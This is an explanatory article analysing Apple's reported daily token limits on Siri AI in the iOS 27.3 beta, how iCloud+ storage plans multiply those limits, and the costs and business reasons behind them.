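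The 20 free tokens cover ten such requests a day at two tokens each. Requests with more steps use more tokens. To text Mark the address of Annika's party and the time to leave, Siri might need one trip to plan the task, a second to read the party details and ask for the travel time, and a third to write the message. At three tokens per message, the free allowance would cover six messages a day, with two tokens left over. At four, it would cover five.

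Users have little control over how many tokens a request uses, because Siri determines how many steps to take. If Siri picks the wrong party and the user has to ask again, the correction probably uses more tokens. Users could do more with the same 20 tokens if Apple got Siri to finish common tasks in fewer steps.

Counting trips fits Apple's statement that limits vary with the complexity of a request, but it is only a rough measure of the computing a request uses. Summarizing a long report keeps a server busy for longer than answering a one-line question, even if each takes one trip. Apple may count such heavy work as more than one token, although pdfu's example can be explained without this.

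Whether ten or so requests a day is "generous" depends on what people use Siri for. Gizchina says 20 tokens is probably enough for people who mostly want alarms and music, but tight for anyone who wants the smarter assistant Apple advertised. Alarms don't use any tokens, so this comparison makes the limit look more generous than it is. A Reddit user quoted by iMore doubted that people use Siri often enough to run out. That may be true of people who keep their old Siri habits, but someone who uses Siri AI in place of a chatbot could easily ask ten questions while planning one trip.

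### The claim of a cut from 320 to 20

The claim that Apple is cutting the free allowance from 320 to 20 spread on December 1 and 2. *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy* (Marteklas, 2026), an article on the Polish technology site CHIP, traces it to a post on r/MacOSBeta, a Reddit forum for people who test Mac software. The poster had studied the system logs of macOS 27.3 beta 2, which record what a Mac's software is doing.

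The post covers three of the four categories. The percentages in the last column follow from its figures.

| Category | Daily allowance per device in 27.2 | In 27.3 beta 2 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 93.75% |
| Images | 120 | 10 | 91.7% |
| Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 96.4% |

The figures for beta 2 match pdfu's exactly, but the two sources may not be independent. iMore credits the 320-to-20 comparison to pdfu and links to pdfu's own summary, along with a discussion on a different Reddit forum, r/apple. pdfu and the Reddit user may be the same person, or one may have relied on the other. In either case, the match is much weaker support than if two people had found the figures separately, one in the code and the other in the logs.

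Logs are somewhat better evidence than code because they record what the system did on a particular machine, in this case a Mac. The figure of 20 is also supported by pdfu's reading of the iPhone beta, but the 320 seems to come from the Mac alone, even though headlines applied it to iPhones. The logs Marteklas describes come from version 27.3, and she doesn't explain how the Reddit user obtained the numbers for 27.2.

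News sites disagree about which unit the allowance is measured in. AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) refers to "queries", and iMore to requests. Kowalski (2026), in *Siri AI's Daily Limit Falls From 320 to 20*, gives the allowance as 20 tokens, down from 320. In November, Chawake also described the new limit as 20 tokens, but five days later, in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (2026), described a drop from 320 requests to 20 for free users. Marteklas gives the old limit as 320 requests and the new one as 20 "units", and warns that a complex request can use two or more units.

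The size of the cut depends on the unit. If both limits are in tokens, a person could ask for an open bookshop 160 times a day before and can ask 10 times now, which is the reported cut of 93.75 percent. If the old limit counted whole requests and the new one counts tokens, the number falls from 320 to 10, a cut of almost 97 percent. Both limits are more likely to be in tokens, because otherwise Apple would have had to change how it counts between two consecutive versions. Either way, "20 requests" is misleading, because a person can make that many only if each request needs a single trip.

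In the beta 2 logs, starting a new conversation with Siri also uses at least one unit, even if the user asks nothing. Marteklas says this may be a bug, and it probably is, because an empty conversation gives the server nothing to process. If it remained in the release, a person could use up the free allowance by opening and closing Siri 20 times.

### Limits already in force before iOS 27.3

If the figure of 320 is right, Siri AI already had a daily limit in version 27.2, which Apple released on October 26. Few people would have noticed it, because 320 requests over 16 waking hours is one every three minutes, or one every six minutes if the number counts tokens and each request uses two. One of the Reddit users iMore quotes hadn't known there was a limit.

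In a post listed in *Posts under Machine Learning & AI topic*, a section of Apple's developer forum, someone complained that Apple's servers had been refusing their requests since iOS 27 was publicly released in September. Their log showed the error "deniedDueToUserDeviceRateLimit", which suggests a limit on the individual device. It also mentioned a limit applied from "cached denials", so the device apparently stores a refusal and blocks later requests without asking the server again. The person had subscribed to the largest iCloud plan hoping for a higher limit, but nothing changed. This is consistent with Apple's support text, since the plans only raise limits starting with version 27.3.

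This complaint doesn't confirm the figure of 320. The writer asked how many requests Apple allowed per day or per second, and a "rate limit" usually restricts how fast requests arrive, not how many a person can make in a day. The complaint also concerns a developer's use of the server models, which has its own category. The October count of about 450 is better evidence. Like the complaint, it concerns third-party apps, but it shows that Apple allowed hundreds of server requests a day in at least one category, so 320 for Siri AI is plausible.

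Early limits of this size would also help explain why Apple's two texts of September 9 conflict on whether limits already applied. Both could be accurate if iOS 27 launched with high limits, meant to stop extreme use, and Apple was planning lower ones that customers could pay to raise. On this reading, iOS 27.3 lowers the existing limits on Siri AI from a level that hardly anyone reaches to one that a regular user might reach in a morning.

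### The Macworld test

Macworld's Mahmoud Itani reached the limit after a handful of fairly light tasks, according to Gizchina, even though his 2 TB plan raises the allowance to as much as five times the standard device limit.

iTouch.hu's *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Itani's article, adds some details. The tasks included sending a message and getting the weather. He used an iPhone, an Apple TV and other devices, and he shared the plan with his family. Once he reached the limit, Siri switched to a less capable model that couldn't handle complex tasks. The summary appeared on November 19, three days after beta 2, so he was most likely using that version. It isn't reliable on every point, since it calls 2 TB the largest plan and then recommends the 6 TB one.

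Itani's experience is hard to reconcile with the leaked budget, which works out to 100 tokens a day (five times 20). If "a handful" means five or six tasks, each would have used 17 to 20 tokens, but finding an open bookshop uses two. Under Apple's rules, a simple text message shouldn't count at all.

The family plan may account for part of the gap. According to iMore, a subscriber's devices and participating family members share the extra allowance from a paid plan, while each device has its own standard limit. If Itani's family had already used the shared part, he would have had 20 tokens left on his iPhone. Seven tasks at three tokens each would have exceeded that, and the tokens used to open a conversation would have made him reach the limit sooner. Beta 2 may also have counted everyday requests by mistake or failed to apply the higher limit for his plan.

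His test is the only one of these reports in which someone ran out while using Siri AI normally, so it is useful evidence that the beta's limit can affect ordinary use even on a paid plan. But it is one person's experience with test software, and without a count of his and his family's requests, it can't confirm or rule out the figure of 20 tokens.

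## How each iCloud+ plan raises the limit

The cheapest iCloud+ plan that raises the daily limits is the 200 GB plan, which costs $2.99 a month in the United States and allows up to twice the free use. The largest plan allows up to 20 times the free use, and the 50 GB plan does not raise the limits. A plan's extra use appears to be shared among all of the subscriber's devices and family members, so a household with several phones gets less than the full multiple per phone.

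The table below combines the limits in Apple's November support text, as Hackett reproduces them, with US prices from Gizchina and MacRumors' *'Apple One' Subscribers Will Receive Two New Perks on iOS 27* (2026). The camera counts come from the September version of Apple's support page.

| Plan | US price per month | Daily limit, Siri AI and other features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | Home cameras with AI summaries |
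|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (5 GB) | $0 | Standard device limit | No | None |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard device limit | No | None |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2× | Yes | None |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5× | Up to 5× access | 1 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10× | Up to 10× access | 2 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20× | Up to 20× access | 5 |

Apple uses the same multiples for Siri AI and the other limited features, and the leaked token budgets match them. According to IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026), a Chinese summary of pdfu's findings, the 2 TB plan raises the image budget from 10 tokens a day to 50, and the budgets for Shortcuts and third-party apps from 5 tokens to 25 each.

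The multiples look less generous next to the old free limits. If the 320 daily requests Chawake reported for Siri AI were tokens, someone with one device would need the 12 TB plan to match the old free limit. That plan allows up to 400 tokens, and the 6 TB plan allows up to 200. In Shortcuts, even the 12 TB plan would allow only 100 tokens, compared with a reported 140 before. Few people needed as much as the old limits allowed, though.

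### AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts

For most features, a larger plan only raises the usage limit. In Shortcuts, plans of 200 GB or more also give access to a better model, AFM Cloud Pro. People with a free account or the 50 GB plan can still use AFM Cloud and the on-device model there. This restriction applies only to Shortcuts, so it doesn't mean that Siri AI uses a weaker model for people who don't pay.

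Apple doesn't say how many AFM Cloud Pro requests the 200 GB plan includes. Its table lists only "Access" for that plan and "Up to 5× Access" for the 2 TB plan. If the multiple is relative to the 200 GB plan, the 2 TB plan allows up to five times as much use of AFM Cloud Pro but only two and a half times as much use of Siri AI. The leaked budget of 5 tokens for Shortcuts must describe AFM Cloud rather than AFM Cloud Pro, because it applies to free accounts, which can't use AFM Cloud Pro.

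### Apple One

Apple One subscribers should get the limits that match their bundle's storage. The smallest bundle has 50 GB, so it doesn't raise the limit. Apple One Family has 200 GB, for up to twice the standard limit, and Apple One Premier has 2 TB, for up to five times the standard limit.

*Apple One's high-end tier is getting harder to resist in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) lists higher limits and the new Home features as reasons to upgrade to Premier. Family subscribers already get a smaller increase in the limits, so only the Home features require Premier.

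Apple's table doesn't cover people who combine Apple One with a separate storage plan. For example, someone with Premier and a 6 TB plan has 8 TB in total. Apple could apply only the 6 TB plan's limit, which is 10 times the standard limit, or it could add the extra use from both plans. Adding them would give 14 times the standard limit (1 from the free allowance, 9 from the 6 TB plan and 4 from Premier).

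### Which allowance a device uses first

A device uses its own free allowance before the extra use from the plan, according to IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026), which summarizes MacRumors' coverage of the beta. Gizchina describes the same order. This benefits the subscriber because a phone's free allowance expires at the end of the day and nobody else can use it. Using it first leaves the plan's extra use for whoever needs it.

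pdfu's findings, as IT之家 reports them, explain how Apple keeps count. Before a device sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it gets tokens from a separate system called the Token Granting Service. This service knows who the user is and checks what they are entitled to and how much they have left, but it doesn't receive the question. It sends back a batch of single-use tokens, usually five for a feature with a limit, and the device stores them until it needs them.

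A token works only on the device that fetched it, so fetching tokens in batches could waste part of a family's extra use. If devices take tokens from the plan five at a time, a phone that needs only two would be left with three that no other device could use.

### What "up to 5×" means

With the leaked allowance of 20 tokens, someone who has one iPhone and doesn't share their 2 TB plan would get 100 tokens a day, 20 from the phone and 80 from the plan. A request like the one for an open bookshop uses two tokens, so they could make 50 a day, compared with 10 on a free account.

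"Up to 5× Standard Device Limit" is ambiguous for someone with several devices. Apple might allow 100 tokens a day on each device, which would give a subscriber with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac 300 in total. Or each device might keep its own 20 tokens and share an extra 80 from the plan with the others, which would give the same subscriber 140.

Apple's wording fits the shared pool better, though the table alone doesn't settle the question. "Up to" makes sense for a pool, because one device can reach 100 tokens only if no other device has used any of the 80 shared tokens. The reported family rules are stronger evidence. Under them, members share the plan's extra use, and there would be nothing to share if every device had its own 100 tokens. pdfu also found separate pools for the device, the account and the family.

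If the extra use is shared, a plan's value depends heavily on how many devices use it. Four people with one phone each have 80 free tokens a day between them. A 2 TB plan would raise that to 160, which is double rather than five times the free total. Six people on the 200 GB plan would go from 120 tokens to 140, about 17 percent more. One member could still reach the full multiple on a day when the others stayed within their free allowances.

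IT之家 reports that Apple plans to refund some of the tokens spent on simple requests, so that they use up less of the allowance. The refunds were not active in the beta.

### Sharing a plan and the daily reset

A subscriber can share iCloud+ with up to five other family members, each of whom keeps a separate Apple Account, according to Apple's *Share iCloud+ with your family*. They share the extra AI use first come, first served, with no part reserved for any member.

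Suppose four people share a 2 TB plan, and one of them uses 90 tokens in a morning planning a vacation with Siri AI. The first 20 come from that person's phone and the other 70 from the plan. The rest of the family then has 10 shared tokens for the day, plus the 20 on each of their own phones. On the 200 GB plan, the same person would have run out after 40 tokens, leaving no shared tokens for the others.

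This particularly affects Apple One Family, which people buy to share. According to the leaked figures, its 200 GB of storage comes with 20 extra Siri AI tokens a day. Split evenly among six people, that is about three tokens each, enough for one more question about a bookshop.

Khan (2026), in *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited*, reports that unused requests don't carry over, and lists three exceptions to the reset at midnight local time:

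- A family that shares a plan follows the time zone of the person who bought it. If a parent in New York pays, a daughter at college in Los Angeles gets the new day's shared tokens at 9 p.m.
- Travelers follow the time zone of their Apple Account's region. For a visitor from Japan, the limit resets at 7 a.m. in Los Angeles in winter.
- For people who aren't signed in to an account, the limit resets after about 24 hours.

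### What the extra use costs

Apple doesn't charge separately for the extra use, and Gizchina reports that the plans keep their current prices. Readers can still compare the plans by dividing each one's full price by the use it adds. If the multiples include the free allowance, as they do in pdfu's figures, the 2 TB plan, at up to five times the standard limit, adds at most four times that limit to what everybody gets.

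| Plan | Standard limits added | Monthly price per limit added | Monthly price per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | 1 | $2.99 | $14.95 |
| 2 TB | 4 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 6 TB | 9 | $3.33 | $5.00 |
| 12 TB | 19 | $3.16 | $5.00 |

By this measure, the 2 TB plan is the cheapest way to add AI use, and the 6 TB plan is the most expensive. This is because Apple bases its prices on storage, charging almost exactly $5 per terabyte for every plan from 2 TB upward. The 6 TB plan has three times the storage of the 2 TB plan at three times the price, but its AI limit is only twice as high.

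People who already pay for iCloud+ can compare upgrade prices instead. Going from 50 GB to 200 GB costs $2.00 more a month and adds one standard limit, along with AFM Cloud Pro. Going from 200 GB to 2 TB costs $7.00 more and adds three standard limits, or $2.33 each. Going from 2 TB to 6 TB costs $20.00 more and adds five, or $4.00 each, which makes it the worst upgrade for anyone interested only in AI. Going from 6 TB to 12 TB costs $30.00 more and adds ten.

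If the leaked figures are right, a 2 TB subscriber gets 80 extra Siri AI tokens a day, or 2,400 in a 30-day month, at about 0.4 cents each. But few people will use all of them every day. Someone who uses all 80 on four days a month and none on the others pays about 3 cents per token used.

These figures apply to someone who subscribes only for AI, but the price also covers storage. Apple's *iCloud+ plans and pricing* also lists custom email domains, camera recording and Private Relay, which hides a user's internet address from websites. People who already need 2 TB for their photos get the higher limits at no extra cost, while someone with 30 GB of files who only wants more Siri AI requests would leave nearly all of the storage unused.

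IT之家, summarizing MacRumors, reports that Apple offers no further AI use beyond the 12 TB plan, so subscribers who reach that plan's limit have to wait for it to reset.

The calculation also applies only to the United States. Apple changed its iCloud+ prices in some other countries in July, but not in the US, according to MacRumors (2026). Subscribers elsewhere would have to repeat the division with their local prices.

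### Home camera summaries

Apple limits the AI features in its Home app by the number of cameras rather than by daily requests. MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for Enough iCloud Storage Get New iOS 27* lists three such features: written descriptions of recorded events, search across camera clips, and automatic selection of noteworthy clips. They work with cameras that use HomeKit Secure Video.

All three require at least the 2 TB plan. *This Apple Intelligence feature won't work unless you pay for 2TB iCloud+* (Pandey, 2026) reported this in July from a test version of macOS 27. A 200 GB subscriber can record from five cameras but gets no summaries.

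AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence HomeKit Secure Video summaries cost up to $60 per month* (2026) emphasized the cost, which starts at about $10 a month for a single camera. Adding a second camera raises the price per camera to $15.00 on the 6 TB plan. The price per camera on the 12 TB plan is $12.00.

Apple's test software had set much higher limits. In August, Stephen Robles told MacRumors that the fifth developer beta of iOS 27 offered him summaries for up to 15 cameras. He had 8 TB of storage, with 6 TB from one plan and 2 TB from Apple One. In the comments on that article, a reader with Apple One Premier reported being eligible for five cameras and being offered more for buying another 2 TB at $9.99 a month.

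Together, these two reports suggest that the beta allowed five cameras for 2 TB and ten for 6 TB, and that it added the plans' limits together. If so, Apple cut both numbers by 80 percent before the September release. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one user's account and one reader comment about test software.

The reader had nearly a dozen cameras. Under the September rules, Premier covers one of them and the 12 TB plan covers five, although every camera can still record. Apple says on its support page that the camera counts may change.

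### Differences between countries

The clearest exception is the United Kingdom, where no iCloud+ plan, even the 12 TB one, raises the limit for Siri AI. MacRumors attributed this to Apple in a headline on November 17, the day after Apple published its table of plans. The headline mentions only Siri AI, so it's unclear whether British subscribers get higher limits for images or Shortcuts.

Apple hasn't explained the exception, according to AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026). A few days later, AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026) accused Apple of pettiness but also called Apple's reason "entirely unclear".

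pdfu's findings also set the UK apart. The 16 regions with a separate budget for each feature include Canada, Australia, Japan and Mexico, but in places like the UK, Gizchina reports, devices take tokens from a general pool instead. If that pool covers every feature, a person in London who makes a lot of pictures could have fewer requests left for Siri AI, while someone in Toronto would have a separate budget for each.

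Gizchina notes that the cheapest paid plan in Canada gives no extra access. The 50 GB plan in the United States doesn't either, so this doesn't make Canada an exception, though it is sometimes listed as one alongside the UK.

Apple is keeping Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union, but not off Macs and the Vision Pro. Wccftech's *Apple Stores iCloud Data On Government Servers In China* (2026) explains that the Digital Markets Act, an EU law with special rules for the largest technology platforms, covers the iPhone and iPad systems but not the other two. A European Commission spokesperson responded that the decision was Apple's alone. While the restriction lasts, an EU subscriber with an iPhone and a Mac can use Siri AI only on the Mac, and a larger iCloud+ plan can't add requests on the iPhone.

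## Why Apple sells AI use through storage plans, and the objections

Apple likely sells higher AI limits for financial reasons. Every server request costs Apple money, while a customer pays for a device only once. iCloud+ already gives Apple a subscription through which heavy users can pay more. Apple says it limits AI use to keep the service reliable. That is probably one reason for the limits, but it doesn't explain why Apple sells higher ones.

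### Reliability and cost

Apple wrote on its support page in September that the limits exist "to ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone", and it kept that wording in November. Servers can process only a limited number of requests at once, so a few people who send thousands could slow the service for everyone else.

A daily limit stops people from sending too many requests, but it is a crude way to manage busy hours because it treats a request at 3 a.m. like one at 6 p.m. A 12 TB subscriber's request uses as much server capacity as a free user's, so if Apple cared only about reliability, it would have no reason to let some subscribers send 20 times as many requests. Their subscriptions make the service more reliable only if Apple spends the money on more servers.

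Apple doesn't publish what a request costs, but suppose that each trip to a server costs a tenth of a cent. Under the old limit of 320 tokens a day reported for Siri AI, someone who used every token would cost Apple about $117 a year, or $467 over four years with the same iPhone. On the July earnings call that Snell transcribed, Apple reported a gross margin of about 40 percent on its products. At that margin, a $1,000 phone earns Apple about $400 before expenses such as research and marketing, which is less than this customer's AI use would cost over the four years. With a limit of 20 tokens a day, a free user could cost Apple at most about $7 a year, or $29 over four years.

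Hardly anyone uses Siri that much, but without a limit there would be no ceiling on what a device could cost Apple after the sale. Under the same assumption of a tenth of a cent per trip, a paid plan could cover its costs. The 80 extra tokens a day on the 2 TB plan would cost Apple at most $2.40 a month, and the subscriber pays $9.99. If a trip cost one cent, though, the extra tokens could cost $24 a month, and Apple would lose money on its heaviest users.

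Apple accounts for Siri AI as something device buyers have already partly paid for. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026), an account of the November 2 earnings call, includes an explanation from Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer. When Apple sells a device, it sets aside part of the price for bundled services such as Maps, Siri and iCloud, and counts that part as revenue gradually over the device's life. Starting in the December quarter, the amount set aside also covers Siri AI. Apple counts the cost of running Siri AI on servers as part of the cost of its Services business, which includes its subscriptions, the App Store and advertising.

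Apple's server costs grow when a customer asks more questions, but the amount it sets aside doesn't. Serving owners of older phones adds to the expense. Someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in 2023 can use Siri AI, although Apple presumably set aside nothing for it at the time.

### What Apple spends on AI

Apple spends much less on data centers than the companies that build the largest AI models. *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of Apple's annual report, gives the company's capital spending as $9.04 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September. That is about 2 percent of its $479 billion revenue, and it covers all of Apple's buildings and equipment, not just AI servers. Oracle, which rents out computing power, spent $28.5 billion in three months.

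But much of Apple's AI spending falls outside capital spending. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the rest goes to rent and licenses, with payments scheduled through 2030. This fits Tim Cook's statement in July that Apple uses both its own data centers and other companies' clouds. Cook added that Apple was spending "quite a bit more" on AI in general, partly in operating expenses and partly elsewhere in its accounts. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) puts operating expenses at up to $20.8 billion a quarter. Most of that pays for people and research, so limits on Siri AI would do little to reduce it.

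The payments to Google are less certain. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was close to a deal to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model. Apple and Google gave no price when they announced their collaboration two months later. If the payment is a flat fee, it stays the same however often people use Siri, so daily limits don't reduce it. Hosting costs rise with use, because Apple needs more processors when more people send requests at the same time. Limits therefore allow Apple to rent fewer processors, which *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) identifies as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

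Rijo puts Siri requests at 2.5 billion a day, about one for each active Apple device. If every request cost a tenth of a cent on a server, Apple would pay about $900 million a year. At one cent each, it would pay about $9 billion. Both totals are too high for now, since many of those requests are for timers and many of the devices can't run Siri AI. But they show why Apple would be careful about unlimited use. If people go from one simple request a day to ten complex ones, the bill grows by much more than ten times.

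Apple could easily afford the lower figure. Its Services business had revenue of $31.6 billion in the September quarter, according to MacDailyNews (2026), and Rijo reports a gross margin of about 76 percent. A cost of $900 million a year would reduce that margin by less than one percentage point, while $9 billion would reduce it by about seven. So the limits protect the Services business from a cost that could grow quickly, though Apple doesn't need them to stay profitable today.

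Apple's costs are also rising because memory chips have become much more expensive. Apple has raised its product prices in response, but still expects its overall gross margin to fall from 47.9 percent in the September quarter to between 45 and 46 percent in the December quarter. Higher memory prices make it harder for Apple to give away a service that costs more with every use, though they didn't cause the limits.

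### What Apple gains from using iCloud+

Services is Apple's most profitable business, and investors watch how fast it grows. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts Services revenue at $91.7 billion for the first nine months of the fiscal year. Adding the September quarter brings the total to $123.3 billion, about 13 percent more than the year before and roughly a quarter of Apple's revenue. But growth slowed to just under 10 percent in the last quarter, which Snell calls the lowest rate in three years. Exchange rates seem to have been a major reason.

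Cloud services and advertising were already the main source of growth in Services, according to an Apple filing that PPC Land quotes. Both Parekh and John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive, mentioned iCloud+ on the November call. Ternus also said that free features running on Apple's servers would have limits and that people would be able to pay for more through iCloud+, according to *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026). Snell thinks analysts were glad to hear that Apple had a plan to earn Services revenue from AI. One of them, Amit Daryanani of Evercore ISI, had already called the limits a potential "monetization lever", according to MacRumors.

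If Apple had sold a separate Siri subscription, it would have had to persuade people to pay for an assistant they were used to getting for free, and people who already pay for iCloud+ would have faced another monthly charge. With the bundle, existing subscribers on the 200 GB plan and above get higher limits automatically. This uses some of Apple's server time and brings in no new money from those subscribers, but it gives them another reason to keep paying.

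The new revenue comes from subscribers who upgrade to a larger plan. A US subscriber who goes from 200 GB to 2 TB pays $84 more a year. About 12 million such upgrades would bring in $1 billion, the amount Apple reportedly agreed to pay Google, although Apple would also have to provide the storage and the extra AI use. Twelve million is less than 1% of Apple's more than 1.5 billion paid subscriptions of all kinds, but Apple hasn't published how many people have iCloud+.

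Storage may also keep subscribers on the larger plans. Someone who moves to 2 TB during a month of heavy Siri use might start keeping all their photos and backups there. By the time they need Siri less, they may have more than 200 GB of files and can't easily return to a smaller plan. A subscription that sold only AI would be much easier to cancel.

The higher limits are one of several additions to iCloud+. Apple has also added its television and games services to the plans in many countries, and Snell sees this as part of a gradual change from a storage plan to a general membership. *iCloud+ keeps getting better, here’s what’s new for subscribers* (Christoffel, 2026) listed higher AI limits among the benefits in October, more than a month before Apple announced that they would begin with iOS 27.3. The bundle thus helped Apple by letting it promote the higher limits before anyone could use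 them or know how large they were.

### How Google and OpenAI charge

Google has sold storage and AI together since February 2024. Its first combined plan cost $19.99 a month in the United States and included 2 TB of storage and Google's most capable Gemini model at the time. The same storage without that model cost $9.99, so customers could see that the AI added $10. Apple charges $9.99 a month for 2 TB and includes the higher AI limits.

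That makes Apple's plan cheaper, but not better value for everyone. Google's subscribers paid for a stronger model than free users got. Apple's 2 TB subscribers get more use of the same Siri AI as free users, and a better model only in Shortcuts.

Google has also published specific limits. In September 2025, it listed 5 prompts a day to its best model for free users, 100 for subscribers to its $19.99 plan and 500 for those on a much more expensive plan. Two months later, after releasing a new model, it replaced the number for free users with a general description and a warning that limits could change often. Google has introduced newer models since then, so these figures show how a company can describe its limits but may not match what its customers get now.

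OpenAI sells AI use without storage. For someone with few files who wants a chatbot, ChatGPT Plus ($19.99 a month in 2024) is a simpler purchase than iCloud+. But Plus raises the limit only for ChatGPT, which can't search a person's messages and act in their apps the way Siri AI can.

Samsung, too, may soon have to decide how open to be about any AI usage limits. Gizchina reports that the company is building its own private cloud for Galaxy AI, the AI features of its phones.

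### Paying for storage to get more AI

The most practical objection is that people who want more AI use have to buy storage they may not need, starting with the 200 GB plan.

The objection isn't serious at $2.99 a month, because the plan costs much less than a typical chatbot subscription and a separate Siri plan might well have cost more. It is stronger for people who need much more AI use. Anyone who uses up the 2 TB plan's AI allowance has to move to the 6 TB plan, at $29.99 a month. That is $10 more than ChatGPT Plus cost in 2024, and it includes another 4 TB of storage.

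The bundle works well for people whose needs for AI and storage grow together, such as families with several phones full of photos. But a student who wants more help with email has no obvious need for more storage. Apple could fix this by selling extra AI use separately, as some people expected after Cook's remarks in July.

### Multiples of an unknown number

Apple tells customers that the 2 TB plan gives them up to five times the standard device limit, but doesn't say what that limit is. Hackett calls Apple's table a "Bezos chart", after the graphs without numbers that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, used in presentations.

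The missing number matters because Apple can change it without changing the table. If the reported figures are right, five times the old limit would have been 1,600 tokens a day, while five times the new limit is 100. A customer comparing the plans would see the same multiple in both cases.

Apple's best defense is that the limit varies with demand and the complexity of each request. Any single published number would sometimes be wrong, and people might feel cheated if they got less on a busy day. Google withdrew a published figure soon after a new model came out, which gives this defense some support.

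But Apple could publish a range, a guaranteed minimum or a few examples of what a typical day's allowance covers. Even a counter in Settings would help customers decide whether to upgrade. Gizchina accepts that Apple should charge for heavy use because servers cost money, but objects mainly to Apple hiding the limits. This is the strongest complaint, because Apple could address it without giving up any revenue.

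### A feature people thought they had bought

Gizchina also complains that Apple sold Siri AI as a headline feature of iOS 27 and then required an iCloud upgrade for the full version. Apple did use Siri AI to promote its devices. When Apple (2026) announced its quarterly results in November, Ternus listed the assistant with the new iPhones and Macs in the holiday lineup. Apple also sets aside part of a device's price for Siri AI, which supports the idea that buyers have paid for it.

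"Full version" is an exaggeration, though. Free users get the same Siri AI as subscribers until they reach their limit, and everyday requests keep working after that. Apple also announced limits on the first day, but did not make clear that they applied to Siri AI.

iCloud itself offers a useful comparison. Parekh named it as one of the services included in the price of a device, and Apple has long given people 5 GB and charged for more. By that standard, a limited amount of Siri AI with a paid upgrade is normal. Maps was on the same list, however, and people don't run out of directions in the afternoon. Customers could reasonably have expected an assistant built into the phone to work like Maps.

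How fair the arrangement is depends largely on the size of the free allowance. If it covers what most owners do in a day, Apple has delivered the feature it advertised and is charging only unusually heavy users. The leak suggests a limit of about ten complex requests, in which case people who use Siri AI the way Apple demonstrated it could run out regularly. Buyers who got their phones in September would then have the best grounds for complaint, because they would have started with a much higher limit.

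### Limits on a weaker model

Viticci isn't surprised that Apple limits use of its cloud models, since the rest of the industry does the same. He finds it funny to have to worry about limits on models he considers "quite bad" next to the leading ones. He imagines people begging Ternus to reset their Siri AI limits, as people already beg an OpenAI employee for resets.

Apple has to pay for the processors and electricity that run its model, even if a competitor's model would give better answers. How the model ranks against others therefore has little to do with whether Apple needs a usage limit.

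The customers most likely to pay Apple for more Siri AI requests are those who rely on it for tasks that involve their own messages, notes and apps, such as finding the address of a party and telling a friend when to leave. Siri AI has an advantage in these tasks, so people have fewer alternatives. For a question about history or a recipe, a customer who has run out of requests can open another chatbot and may get a better answer for free. Apple can't expect many people to buy a larger plan for that.
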